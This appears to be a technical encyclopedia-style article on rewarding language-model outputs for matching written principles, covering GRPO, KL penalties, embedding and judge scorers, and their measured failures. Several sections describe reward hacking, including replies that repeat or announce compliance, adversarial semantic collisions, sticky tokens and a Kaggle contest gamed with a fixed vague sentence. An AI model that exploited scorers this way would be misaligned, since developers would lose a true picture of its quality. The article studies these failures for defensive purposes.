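# Rewarding AI Outputs for Matching Written Principles, and How Such Rewards Are Exploited

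## How a written principle becomes a reward

Developers can train an AI model by scoring its outputs against a written principle and adjusting the model to make high-scoring outputs more common. A written principle is a sentence in ordinary language that states a property outputs should have, such as brevity or candour about doubt. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) trace the practice to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which a fixed list of principles guided feedback from an AI model. They call a list that applies to every prompt a "constitution" and criteria specific to one prompt a "rubric". A principle is easy to write and change, whereas the usual alternative needs thousands of human comparisons. But training requires a numerical score, so something has to convert the principle and the output into a number, and most failures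 arise in that step.

### Four replies to one question

The running example is the principle "The reply should say when the evidence is uncertain." A user asks whether vitamin D tablets prevent colds, and trials disagree on the answer. The four replies below are invented.

| Name | Reply | Meets the principle? |
|---|---|---|
| Complying | "Possibly a little. Some trials found slightly fewer colds among people taking vitamin D and others found no difference, so nobody can promise it will work for you." | Yes |
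| Opposite | "Yes. The evidence is not uncertain: vitamin D tablets prevent colds." | No |
| Repeating | "The reply should say when the evidence is uncertain." | No |
| Announcing | "This reply says when the evidence is uncertain. Vitamin D tablets prevent colds, so take one every day." | No |

The reply that complies with the principle shares almost no vocabulary with it, while the replies that fail share a lot. The announcing reply is probably the worst of them, because it claims to comply while giving unhedged advice.

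### The training loop

*Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) describes a loop that covers most methods of this kind. The model in training, called the policy, produces outputs for a prompt. A scorer turns each output into a number. An update then makes the policy more likely to produce outputs like the high-scoring ones, and the loop repeats with new outputs.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the loop on about 20,000 medical prompts. Their policy, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 replies to each prompt. A second model, gpt-4o-mini, scored the replies against criteria specific to that prompt, and the update shifted the policy toward the higher-scoring ones. The score alone determines which replies the update favours. If a reply that complies and a reply that only announces that it complies both score 0.8, training favours them equally. The score is therefore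 a proxy reward, a stand-in for the quality that the developer wants.

The simplest way to use a scorer skips the update. In best-of-n selection, the developer draws n outputs from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, write it as

$$y = y_{k^*}, \qquad k^* = \arg\max_{1 \le k \le n} r(x, y_k)$$

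where x is the prompt, the y's are the n outputs and r is the score. The policy's weights stay the same, yet the outputs that reach the user can change a great deal. Suppose the policy writes the announcing reply once in a hundred attempts and the scorer ranks it above everything else. With n = 16, selection returns it about 15% of the time; with n = 100, about 63%.

Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, does change the weights. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a reinforcement learning method that compares outputs for the same prompt with one another. For a group of G outputs with rewards r₁ to r_G, each output gets an advantage:

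$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The update raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move an output's probability far in one step.

Suppose a poor scorer gives 0.6 to the complying reply, 0.6 to the opposite reply, 1.0 to the repeating reply and 0.8 to the announcing reply. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.17, so the advantages are −0.90, −0.90, +1.51 and +0.30. Training now makes the complying reply, the only good one, less likely, and penalizes it exactly as much as the opposite reply, which denies the doubt.

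Because of the division, the advantages would have been identical if the same four scores had been 0.706, 0.706, 0.710 and 0.708. A scorer whose scores are close together can therefore affect training as strongly as one whose scores are spread out, even when the differences are noise. If every output in a group gets the same reward, the advantages are all zero and the scorer contributes nothing to the update, as *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out for groups that all succeed or all fail. This also means that a good scorer cannot reinforce a complying reply that the policy never writes.

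### The KL penalty

A policy that maximises a score alone may drift toward whatever the scorer gets wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason for adding a penalty on distance from a reference policy, often the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The objective becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

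The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the logarithm of each output's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. The coefficient β controls how strongly the objective penalizes divergence from the reference policy.

Beirami and colleagues restate the exact solution to this objective, which is to multiply the reference probability of each output by e^(r/β) and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. In the example above, the repeating reply outscores the complying reply by 0.4. The solution therefore multiplies the odds of the repeating reply against the complying reply by about 55 at β = 0.1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.04. Real GRPO runs normalise the rewards and stop well short of this optimum, so these figures don't predict their results, but they do show that the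 penalty slows the move toward a wrongly favoured reply without changing its direction.

The number of outputs sampled and the strength of the penalty vary widely between papers. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 outputs per question and a penalty coefficient of 0.04. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 outputs per question and set the coefficient at 0.001. It also replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps, which allows far more drift over a whole run. *AgentMath* (2025) omits the penalty to encourage exploration.

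*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty the most common defence against exploitation of a proxy reward, but the evidence that it works is thinner than its popularity suggests. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) tested it with a reference evaluation, a separate and more trusted measure of quality that gives no reward during training. In this case, the measure was a "gold-standard" reward model. At a given distance from the starting policy, the penalty raised the proxy reward but brought no measurable gain in the gold score. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found that the penalty can also do harm. In a setting where training had been suppressing exploitative outputs, raising β to 0.3 cancelled the suppression and cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. The penalty keeps the policy close to the base model's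 mix of good and bad accepted outputs, so it helps only if training would otherwise have ended with a worse mix.

KL divergence is also used to measure optimisation pressure, or how hard the policy is pushed toward high scores. For best-of-n, many papers report the divergence as log n − (n−1)/n, which is about 3.6 for n = 100. Beirami and colleagues proved that this is only an upper bound. With two equally likely outputs, for instance, the true value never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, however large n is. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that reinforcement learning needs more divergence than best-of-n to exploit a reward model, though the relation between proxy and gold scores looked similar for both. This similarity makes best-of-n a reasonable preview of what a scorer will encourage in training, and it takes little compute.

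### What produces the number

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and gives related texts similar embeddings. The score is the cosine of the angle between the output's embedding and that of the written text, known as the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when the two point the same way. In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used such a reward to train a model to write Tibetan. They compared each output with a reference text, set scores below a threshold to zero and rescaled the rest to run from 0 to 1. They also added a rule-based check on the script, because their multilingual embedding model could otherwise reward text that mixed languages. CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, places images and texts in the same embedding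 space, so the method also works for images. These scores take little compute, but an output can score well because it shares a topic with the written text, even if it doesn't agree with it.

An entailment model takes a premise and a hypothesis and returns the probability that the premise implies the hypothesis. Here the reply is the premise. The principle itself is a poor hypothesis because a reply about vitamin D implies nothing about what replies *should* do, so the developer has to rewrite it as a claim such as "The evidence on vitamin D and colds is uncertain." Unlike cosine similarity, the score has a direction, and a reply that says the opposite should score low. Whether it does depends on the sentence pairs used to train the model.

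A judge is a language model with a prompt that asks whether, or how well, an output meets a written text. It can take the principle as it stands. With a rubric of k criteria, Gunjal and colleagues had the judge mark each criterion as met (c = 1) or not met (c = 0) and averaged the marks with weights w:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Another version gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single rating from 1 to 10, which worked somewhat better overall but is harder to inspect. In both versions, the judge's prompt includes the policy's reply, so text claiming that the reply meets the criteria can influence the score.

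The usual alternative to a written principle is to train a reward model to predict which of two outputs people will choose. The model gives each output a score r. Under the standard Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that a person prefers output a to output b is σ(r_a − r_b), where σ is the logistic function, so training pushes the chosen output's score above the rejected one's. The standard of quality stays implicit in people's choices, called preference labels, which are expensive to collect. The two approaches can also be combined. For the helpfulness reward in *DeepSeek-R1*, the reward model learned from 66,000 pairs judged by an earlier DeepSeek model instead of by people.

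### Reference answers, sources and principles

All of these scorers compare an output with one of three things, which discussions of them often conflate. The first is a reference answer that the output should resemble, such as a doctor's own reply about vitamin D. The second is a source text or image that the output should agree with, such as a summary of the trials. The third is a principle, which names a property the output should have and contains no information about vitamin D.

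The same scorer can compare outputs with different targets. *Source-Grounded Semantic Reinforcement Learning for Low-Resource Target-Language Generation* (2026) trained a model to produce Tibetan from Chinese and tested the embedding reward against both a Tibetan reference and the Chinese source. Gunjal and colleagues varied the text that a judge used to grade replies. A policy trained on the judge's unaided rating scored 23.9% on a held-out part of HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with grading criteria from physicians. Training with a reference answer in the judge's prompt raised the score to 31.7%, and training with a rubric derived from a reference answer raised it to 35.9%. HealthBench grades by rubric, which may favour the policy trained on one. Still, the improvement from adding a reference answer suggests that much of the judge's usefulness came from the text it was given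 alongside the reply.

A principle is harder to score by similarity than a reference answer or a source, because the highest score goes to a copy of the target. A copy of the reference answer is a good output, and a copy of the source at least agrees with the source. A reply that repeats the principle is useless, but its cosine similarity is exactly 1, so no reply about vitamin D can beat it, however good the embedding model is.

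The evidence here comes from search, with a query in place of the written principle. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) searched for texts by properties a user might want to find, such as hedging in model responses. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", ordinary embeddings returned a text *about* the problem, while a method built on a language model's internal features returned a text that kept repeating itself. They chose this example from cases where their own method did better, so it illustrates the failure but doesn't show how common it is.

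In *Description-Based Text Similarity*, Ravfogel, Pyatkin and colleagues (2023) tested how well encoders match abstract descriptions to sentences that fit them. They took 201 descriptions, such as "an architect designing a building", and searched almost 10 million Wikipedia sentences for instances. Standard encoders tended to return general remarks about architects instead of, say, a sentence about Frank Lloyd Wright designing a particular house. Crowdworkers accepted between 1.6 and 2.2 of the top five results from these encoders, compared with 3.9 from an encoder that the researchers had trained on pairs of descriptions and matching sentences. This suggests that the problem lies largely in what ordinary encoders learn to treat as similar, and that suitable training fixes much of it. However, those descriptions concerned what a sentence is about, whereas a principle such as "says when the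 evidence is uncertain" concerns how a reply handles its subject. Applying the search results to rewards is also an inference, and it quite possibly understates the problem, because a policy can write new sentences to fit the score, while a search engine can only return existing ones.

### Reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. They called a proxy unhackable if increasing it can never lower the true reward, and showed that this almost never holds across all possible policies. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that this standard is too strict, because a proxy meets it only if it equals the true reward up to scaling. It argues that a useful definition should separate reasonable proxies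 from unrelated ones and set a threshold below which the true reward counts as bad. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe reward hacking in terms of probability, with training moving the policy toward outputs that score well on the proxy and worse on the true objective.

A looser definition is enough for someone building a reward. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward while the desired quality stays the same or falls.

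| | Quality rises | Quality stays flat or falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Proxy reward rises** | Intended result: complying replies spread | Reward hacking: repeating or announcing replies spread |
| **Proxy reward stays flat or falls** | Missed improvement: complying replies spread and earn no credit | Plain failure: replies get worse and the score does not hide it |

The two cells in the top row produce the same rising reward curve, and only a reference evaluation can tell them apart. In a clear example from *DeepSeek-R1*, the reward from DeepSeek-AI's helpfulness reward model rose during training while the policy's results on Codeforces, a competitive-programming test, declined. Programming is an indirect check on helpfulness, but the company responded to the divergence by limiting preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final training stage.

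## Scoring text by embedding similarity

Embedding similarity takes little compute, and it can work as a reward when outputs are compared with a good answer to the prompt. It fails when they are compared with a principle alone, mostly because of how similarity is calculated.

### From two texts to a reward

The developer first chooses an encoder, the model that produces the embeddings. An off-the-shelf encoder may be good enough for English, but Zhang and colleagues had to build their own for Tibetan. They took CINO, a multilingual model with extra Tibetan training, and trained it further on Chinese–Tibetan sentence pairs so that a sentence and its translation had similar embeddings. They checked on a small set of sentence pairs that those closer in meaning scored higher. They then froze the encoder so that reinforcement learning changed only the policy.

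With f as the encoder, the cosine similarity between the output y and the written text y* is

$$s(y,y^*) = \frac{f(y)\cdot f(y^*)}{\lVert f(y)\rVert\,\lVert f(y^*)\rVert}$$

Raw cosines rarely spread evenly between 0 and 1. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, found that the popular E5 family of encoders gave cosines between 0.6 and 1 to sentence pairs that people had rated as nearly unrelated. A cosine of 0.7 can therefore mean a loose paraphrase under one encoder and a change of subject under another, so a threshold copied from another project is of little use.

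Zhang and colleagues handled this with a threshold τ, followed by rescaling:

$$R_{\text{sim}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s \le \tau \\[4pt] \dfrac{s-\tau}{1-\tau} & \text{if } s > \tau \end{cases}$$

They set τ to the similarity that the policy had reached after a short round of supervised training. For translation, the average similarity they measured at that stage was 0.5593. If τ is 0.56, outputs with cosines of 0.50, 0.60, 0.72 and 0.80 earn rewards of 0, 0.09, 0.36 and 0.55.

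Under GRPO, group normalisation cancels the rescaling whenever all the outputs in a group are above the threshold. The threshold matters more because it erases the differences between outputs below it, so a group that falls entirely below it gets no guidance from similarity.

Rescaling matters again when the developer adds a second reward. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the rescaled similarity by 1.5 and added 1 if the output passed their script check. They call the check a hard constraint, but because the rewards are added, a mixed-language output still outscores a clean one if its rescaled similarity is more than 0.67 higher. Multiplying the two rewards would prevent this.

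Other developers shape the cosine differently. *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025) compares each output with one from a stronger model and uses an exponent of at least 1 to favour the closest matches. With an exponent of 4, for example, cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 become 0.66 and 0.41. Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, subtracted a baseline instead, because almost any two explanations in their data already had a high cosine:

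$$R_{\text{sim}} = 4\left[\cos(v, v^*) - \cos(v, \bar v)\right]$$

Here v is the output's embedding, v* is the reference answer's, and v̄ is the average embedding of a random set of texts from the dataset. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) uses the same design with a multiplier of 2 and an average over 3,000 texts. The aim is to train a model whose statements of group consensus keep their meaning when the input contains a prompt-injection attack.

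Subtracting a baseline means that the reference answer no longer gets the highest possible score. If the cosine between the reference and the average is 0.8, a copy of the reference scores 0.2 before the multiplier, while a vector that exaggerates whatever sets the reference apart from the average could score up to 0.63. Perhaps no readable text has such an embedding, but training would still push the policy in that direction. Pappone and colleagues acknowledge that a policy could game their reward in ways they had not foreseen.

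### Why a copy of the principle wins

The vitamin D replies show what happens when replies are compared with the principle itself. The table below gives each reply an invented vector of three numbers. The first measures how much the text discusses evidence and how replies should treat it, the second how much it discusses vitamin D and colds, and the third how much doubt (positive) or certainty (negative) it expresses. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, most without such clear meanings. The principle's vector is (4, 0, 1), and the vector for the reference, a doctor's cautious answer, is (2, 4, 1).

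| Reply | Illustrative vector | Cosine with the principle | Cosine with the reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complying | (1, 4, 1) | 0.29 | 0.98 |
| Opposite | (2, 4, −1) | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Repeating | (4, 0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Announcing | (3, 3, 0) | 0.69 | 0.93 |

Scoring replies by their embedding similarity to the principle ranks the only good reply last. Adding a threshold of 0.56 makes the result worse. The reply that complies with the principle then earns 0, while the one that announces its compliance earns 0.29 and the one that repeats the principle earns 1.

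The copy of the principle would get a perfect score in that column even if the invented numbers were different, though the lower scores could change. Applying a threshold or an exponent can't rank a complying reply above the copy, because neither reverses the order of two scores. Subtracting a baseline could even help the copy. If the baseline is an average of ordinary replies, it lowers the score of a complying reply, which resembles them, more than the score of the copy, which doesn't.

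The copy isn't guaranteed to score highest. Some encoders built for search attach different instructions to a query and to the passages it should find, so the same text can get two embeddings and a copy may score a little below 1. The policy still has no incentive to comply unless the encoder places descriptions close to their instances, and Ravfogel and colleagues had to train their encoder to do that. Filtering out exact copies doesn't solve the problem either, because the announcing reply isn't a copy and still scores more than twice as high as the complying one.

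The reference answer corrects most of the ranking, moving the complying reply to the top and the repeating reply to the bottom. But the opposite reply, which flatly denies the doubt, scores only 0.08 below the complying one, and the gap is often smaller with real encoders.

### Topic and wording outweigh truth

Cao measured how eight general-purpose encoders treat negation, using a benchmark of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, with ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A program negated the first sentence of each pair, for example turning "The horse is white" into "The horse is not white". Cao then checked whether each encoder placed the original sentence closer to its negation or to the other sentence in the pair.

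When people had rated the similarity of an original sentence and its partner below 0.2, the encoders placed the original closer to its own negation than to the partner in 99.27% of cases. This is not a serious fault by itself, since a negated sentence keeps the original's subject. But the negation was also closer in 51.57% of cases for pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8. For near-paraphrases, rated above 0.8, the partner was closer in 77.25% of cases and the negation in almost a quarter. For example, people gave a rating of 0.96 to the pair "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". One encoder gave the partner a cosine of 0.82 and the negation 0.94. Of the nine encoders Cao tried on this example, eight scored the negation higher and one gave a tie.

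Newer encoders handle negation better, though unevenly. On SemAntoNeg, a harder test that combines negations with antonyms and offers three candidate paraphrases, the eight encoders averaged 58.64%, compared with 33.33% for guessing. An encoder built on a 7-billion-parameter language model reached 81.78%, but two others built on language models scored 58.52% and 55.03%. Cao also found that reweighting the embedding dimensions, using weights learned from only 200 examples, raised the average of the eight from about 59% to 74%. The embeddings therefore seem to contain information about negation that plain cosine similarity gives little weight.

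Embedding similarity can miss a negation in a long sentence. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026) edited a sentence of more than 40 words about research grants in two ways. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original. Changing it to "may not be available" gave 0.98, so the contradiction scored higher than the harmless edit. This is only one example with one encoder. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compares negations with harmless noise across several encoders, reports stark differences between them, and predicts that the confusion will get worse as sentences grow longer. Length may also matter in training, where replies usually run to many sentences.

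Frias (2026) offers a convincing explanation in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*. Reversing an instruction usually means changing one word, while restating it faithfully can change nearly all of them. On a scale where 1 means the same set of words, a typical reversal in Frias's test sets had a word overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and a full restatement about 0.06. Cosine similarity tracked this overlap. For example, "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" scored 0.9608 against a version that began "Administer the study drug".

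Frias then compared reversals with paraphrases that had equally high word overlap. The two best of nine encoder set-ups ranked the paraphrase above the reversal in 79% to 90% of comparisons, so the popular claim that embeddings can't represent negation is too strong. The test sets were small, with ten pairs per condition and one annotator, and policies don't write outputs with matched word overlap. Without the matching, a single similarity threshold works poorly even with a good encoder, because the best thresholds for texts with high and low word overlap differed by a median of 0.26.

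The same audit included an answer checker from LlamaIndex, a library for building language-model applications. By default, it accepts an answer whose cosine with the reference is at least 0.8. Its false-positive rate, the share of bad outputs that a scorer accepts, was between 42.5% and 85% on Frias's test sets, depending on the encoder. If it were used as a pass-or-fail reward, a large share of reversed answers would pass. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) includes a similar warning that, in medical reports, "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour" may get a high cosine.

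These tests all used fixed texts, so their implications for training are inferred. GRPO magnifies small gaps in reward, so even a small penalty for contradiction would teach a policy something if it were consistent. But it may not be consistent, because two true outputs with different wording may differ more in their cosines with the reference than a true output and a false one do. The update amplifies both kinds of difference without distinguishing between them.

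### Where training on similarity has helped

Pappone and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to explain answers to the Italian medical-school entrance exam, with tutors' explanations as references. The model wrote six explanations for each question. The reward was the similarity score plus three simpler scores for a correct final answer, correct formatting and a non-empty block of reasoning. In other runs, the researchers replaced the similarity score with a language-model judge or with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

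Three language models then compared the resulting explanations in pairs, and the researchers converted the results to Elo ratings. The policy trained on similarity scored 1554.4, compared with 1507.1 for ROUGE-L, 1480.6 for the judge and 1466.8 for the baseline model. Under the standard Elo formula, the similarity policy would win about 57% of comparisons against the ROUGE-L policy and about 62% against the baseline. Accuracy was practically the same under all three rewards, at 0.581 for similarity and 0.580 for the others. The similarity reward therefore improved how the policy explained its answers, while the separate correctness reward presumably kept the answers accurate.

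In translation between Tibetan and Chinese, reinforcement learning with the similarity reward raised similarity less than supervised training on the reference translations did. Zhang and colleagues started with a model trained on only 5,000 examples and used about 90,000 more for reinforcement learning. Average similarity rose from 0.5593 to 0.7164, and BLEU, a measure of overlap in short word sequences, rose from 0.3953 to 0.4519. When they instead used all of the data for supervised training, similarity reached 0.8282.

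A judge, GPT-5.2, also preferred the supervised model's translations, by 59.2% to 33.5%. For Tibetan headlines, it preferred the policy trained on similarity, by 51.2% to 35.1%. After translation training, the similarity policy also retained more Chinese reading comprehension than the supervised model, with an average score of 46.97 against 41.82. The similarity reward seems to help because it constrains the model less than imitation does. This is useful when many headlines would be acceptable and when the developer wants to preserve the model's other abilities.

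### Where it has brought nothing, or done harm

Much of the contrary evidence concerns BERTScore, a metric from 2020 that keeps one embedding for each token (a word or part of a word) instead of one for the whole text. It matches every token in the output with the most similar token in the reference and averages the cosines, which gives a precision P. It does the same from the reference to the output, which gives a recall R, and then combines the two:

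$$P = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\cos(y_i, y^*_j), \qquad R = \frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{j}\max_{i}\cos(y_i, y^*_j), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A copy of the written text again gets the maximum, so BERTScore is no better suited to a bare principle.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, used BERTScore to train a model that reconstructs a text from the internal activations it produces in another language model. They sampled eight reconstructions of each text and paired high-scoring ones with low-scoring ones. They then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better member of each pair more likely relative to the worse one. They separately tested whether a reader could use the reconstruction to answer questions about the original's gist and details.

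| Reward used in training | BERTScore | Gist | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.424 | 0.254 | 0.335 |
| BERTScore | 0.423 | 0.247 | 0.332 |
| Judge's gist score | 0.348 | 0.363 | 0.422 |

Training on BERTScore didn't raise BERTScore. On its own, that is a failure of optimisation, and we still don't know what outputs with a much higher BERTScore would be like. The last row is stronger evidence against the metric, because the reconstructions conveyed more of the original while their BERTScore fell. However, Qwen3-32B supplied both the gist reward and the evaluation, so that gain may be inflated.

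In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct comparison on open-ended requests, including questions from Reddit. They used GRPO to train policies with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, with ROUGE-L, BERTScore or their own small scorer, PrefBERT, as the reward. PrefBERT was trained on about 19,000 rated examples to predict a quality rating from the reference and the output together. GPT-4 and human raters then scored the policies' replies from 1 to 5.

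| Reward | GPT-4, 1.5B policy | GPT-4, 3B policy | Human raters, 3B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.21 |
| ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.31 |
| BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 | 3.23 |
| PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 | 3.36 |

GPT-4 rated both policies lower after training on BERTScore, and the smaller one much lower. The human raters, four members of the research team who rated replies to 150 prompts without knowing which model had written them, saw almost no change in the larger policy. They also gave PrefBERT a smaller lead than GPT-4 did. Among the trained policies, GPT-4 gave its highest rating to one whose replies averaged 710 words, but the human raters ranked that policy second from last. The Elo ratings for the exam explanations came entirely from language models, so they also call for some caution.

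Unlike BERTScore, PrefBERT processes both texts together and has learned from ratings of quality. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences. It does show that having a reference isn't enough, since all three scorers had the same one.

### What the reference has to supply

The favourable and unfavourable results are fairly consistent if a similarity reward can be no more useful than its reference. A tutor's explanation of an exam question contains most of what a good explanation needs, so moving toward it is usually an improvement. An answer from Reddit is only one of many possible replies, and often not a very good one, so a policy loses reward for writing something better. The successful rewards also used more than similarity. Pappone and colleagues checked the final answer separately, and Zhang and colleagues checked the script. When Zhang and colleagues removed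 the script check from a reward that combined BLEU and embeddings, average similarity fell from 0.6175 to 0.2312.

An embedding reward is therefore a reasonable choice when the developer has a strong reference for each prompt, good outputs resemble that reference, and something else checks the facts that changing a single word can reverse. A bare principle doesn't meet the first two conditions, because it doesn't answer any prompt and good outputs don't resemble it.

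A developer could get around this by writing a complying reply to every prompt and using those replies as references. The principle would then influence training only through the people or models that wrote the references. This should work best for principles that change much of a reply's content, and the vitamin D principle isn't one of them. The nearest evidence on expressions of doubt comes from Frias, who tested edits that weakened an obligation, such as changing "must" to "should". In one of two test sets, the deployed encoder placed every such edit closer to the original than any faithful rewrite. Dropping "possibly" from a reply would probably lower its similarity score very little.

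## What optimisation finds in text-similarity scores

Embedding scores are inaccurate for some ordinary texts, for instance when they fail to reflect a negation. With enough attempts, a search or a training run can also find outputs that score well but are unrelated to the written text.

### Searching for unrelated text

In *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020) searched for "semantic collisions", their name for unrelated texts that a model scores as similar to a given input. They started with a fixed number of word positions, each holding an adjustable blend of every word in the vocabulary. Because blends can change smoothly, the researchers could use the gradient of the similarity score to increase it. They then replaced the blends with real words, one position at a time, and repeated both steps until the score stopped rising. To keep the result unrelated, they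 banned the input's content words and the 500 to 2,000 words that the model scored as most similar to the input.

One input was "Does cannabis oil cure cancer? Or are the sellers hoaxing?" The search returned "Pay off your mortgage der Seller chem Wad marijuana scarcity prince", and the model classified this as a paraphrase with at least 99% confidence. The ban on related words evidently missed "marijuana", but no person would call the two texts equivalent.

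The researchers also ran a version of the search that rewarded fluency, using the likelihood of the text under a language model.

| Task | What counts as success | Unconstrained search | Fluent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting paraphrases of Quora questions | Model accepts the collision | 97.3% | 88.8% |
| Retrieving news articles | Irrelevant article moves from about 1,000th place into the top 10 | 49.9% | 12.3% |
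| Choosing a reply in a conversation | Collision ranks first | 99.8% | 86.0% |
| Choosing summary sentences | Collision ranks first | 99.4% | 30.4% |

On every task, the unconstrained collisions scored higher on average than the genuine match, so an optimiser would select them over the right answer. Most of these models process both texts together. The conversation model embeds them separately and multiplies the embeddings, which makes it the closest to an embedding reward, and it was among the easiest to fool.

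Filtering out improbable text works against the unconstrained collisions. A filter strict enough to catch 90% of them discarded at most 5.2% of real text. Against the fluent collisions, the same approach discarded more than 93% of real text on two of the five datasets. A KL penalty in training also favours text to which a language model assigns high probability, so it may rule out incoherent exploits but leave the fluent ones.

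Song and colleagues could calculate gradients through the scorer. A policy trained with GRPO receives only scores, but these are enough to exploit the scorer, mostly because of how embeddings are distributed.

### A direction that most texts share

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sticking to the Mean*, measured the average cosine between vocabulary tokens in 40 embedding models and got values from 0.19 to 0.88. Two unrelated texts would have an average cosine of about 0 if embeddings pointed evenly in all directions, but the embeddings cluster around a common direction.

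A simplified model shows why this can be exploited. Suppose each embedding has length 1 and combines a shared direction c with a part d that is specific to the text, and that the specific parts are at right angles to c and to one another:

$$e_i = \sqrt{m}\,c + \sqrt{1-m}\,d_i$$

Two unrelated texts then have a cosine of m, but a text whose embedding is c, with nothing specific in it, has a cosine of √m with every text. For the encoder sentence-t5-base, m is about 0.8, so unrelated texts would score about 0.80 against one another, and the text with embedding c would score about 0.89 against all of them.

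The baseline that Pappone and colleagues subtracted from their similarity reward removes this advantage. In the simplified model, their formula scores the central text at −0.42 and an ordinary unrelated text at −0.38. Using a plain cosine, or any power of it, does not remove the advantage.

Chen and colleagues call a token "sticky" if inserting it repeatedly into one of two sentences brings their cosine similarity close to the model's average, whatever the sentences mean. Using eight insertions, they found 868 sticky tokens across the 40 models. About 7% were special markers, such as the end-of-text marker, and 22% contained characters from outside the English alphabet, but ordinary words such as "velvet" and "carpet" were also sticky in some models.

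Sticky tokens raise similarity for pairs that start below the average and can lower it for pairs that start above, so using them to game a reward helps bad outputs but can hurt good ones. With sentence-t5-base, they would move an output's cosine similarity with any reference to around 0.8, the default passing threshold of the LlamaIndex answer checker.

It is less clear why particular tokens do this. The researchers conjecture that sticky tokens pull a sentence toward a focal point in the crowded space, and they found that these tokens attract an outsized share of the model's attention in sentence-t5-base. However, crowding doesn't predict how many sticky tokens a model has. One model with an average cosine of 0.26 had 103, while another with an average of 0.73 had two. These counts are only roughly comparable because the cut-off for stickiness varied by model.

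The damage also varied between models. Inserting sticky tokens cut sentence-t5-base's retrieval score on NFCorpus, a standard search benchmark, from 28.6 to 13.7, while inserting ordinary tokens left it at 28.5. A larger model, UAE-Large-V1, was almost unaffected on the same test.

### The prompt-recovery contest

In 2024 the data-science site Kaggle ran a contest that became a public attack on the embedding model sentence-t5-base. Entrants saw a text and a version rewritten by Google's Gemma model, and had to guess the prompt used for the rewrite. Their score was the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the guess and the real prompt, cubed to penalise wrong answers more heavily.

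Yüksel's *Adversarial inputs in embedding spaces* lists scores for guesses at the prompt "Convert this text into a sea shanty". "Convert this text into a song" scored 0.638. The vague guess "Make this text better" scored 0.621, higher than the 0.609 for "Convert this text into song lyrics", which correctly described the kind of rewrite.

Vague guesses scored well whatever text they were compared with. One entrant's write-up, *Solution Summary*, reports a public score of 0.63 for submitting the same sentence, beginning "Please improve this text", for every item. An ensemble of four fine-tuned language models scored 0.64, and adding the fixed sentence to its guesses raised that to 0.66.

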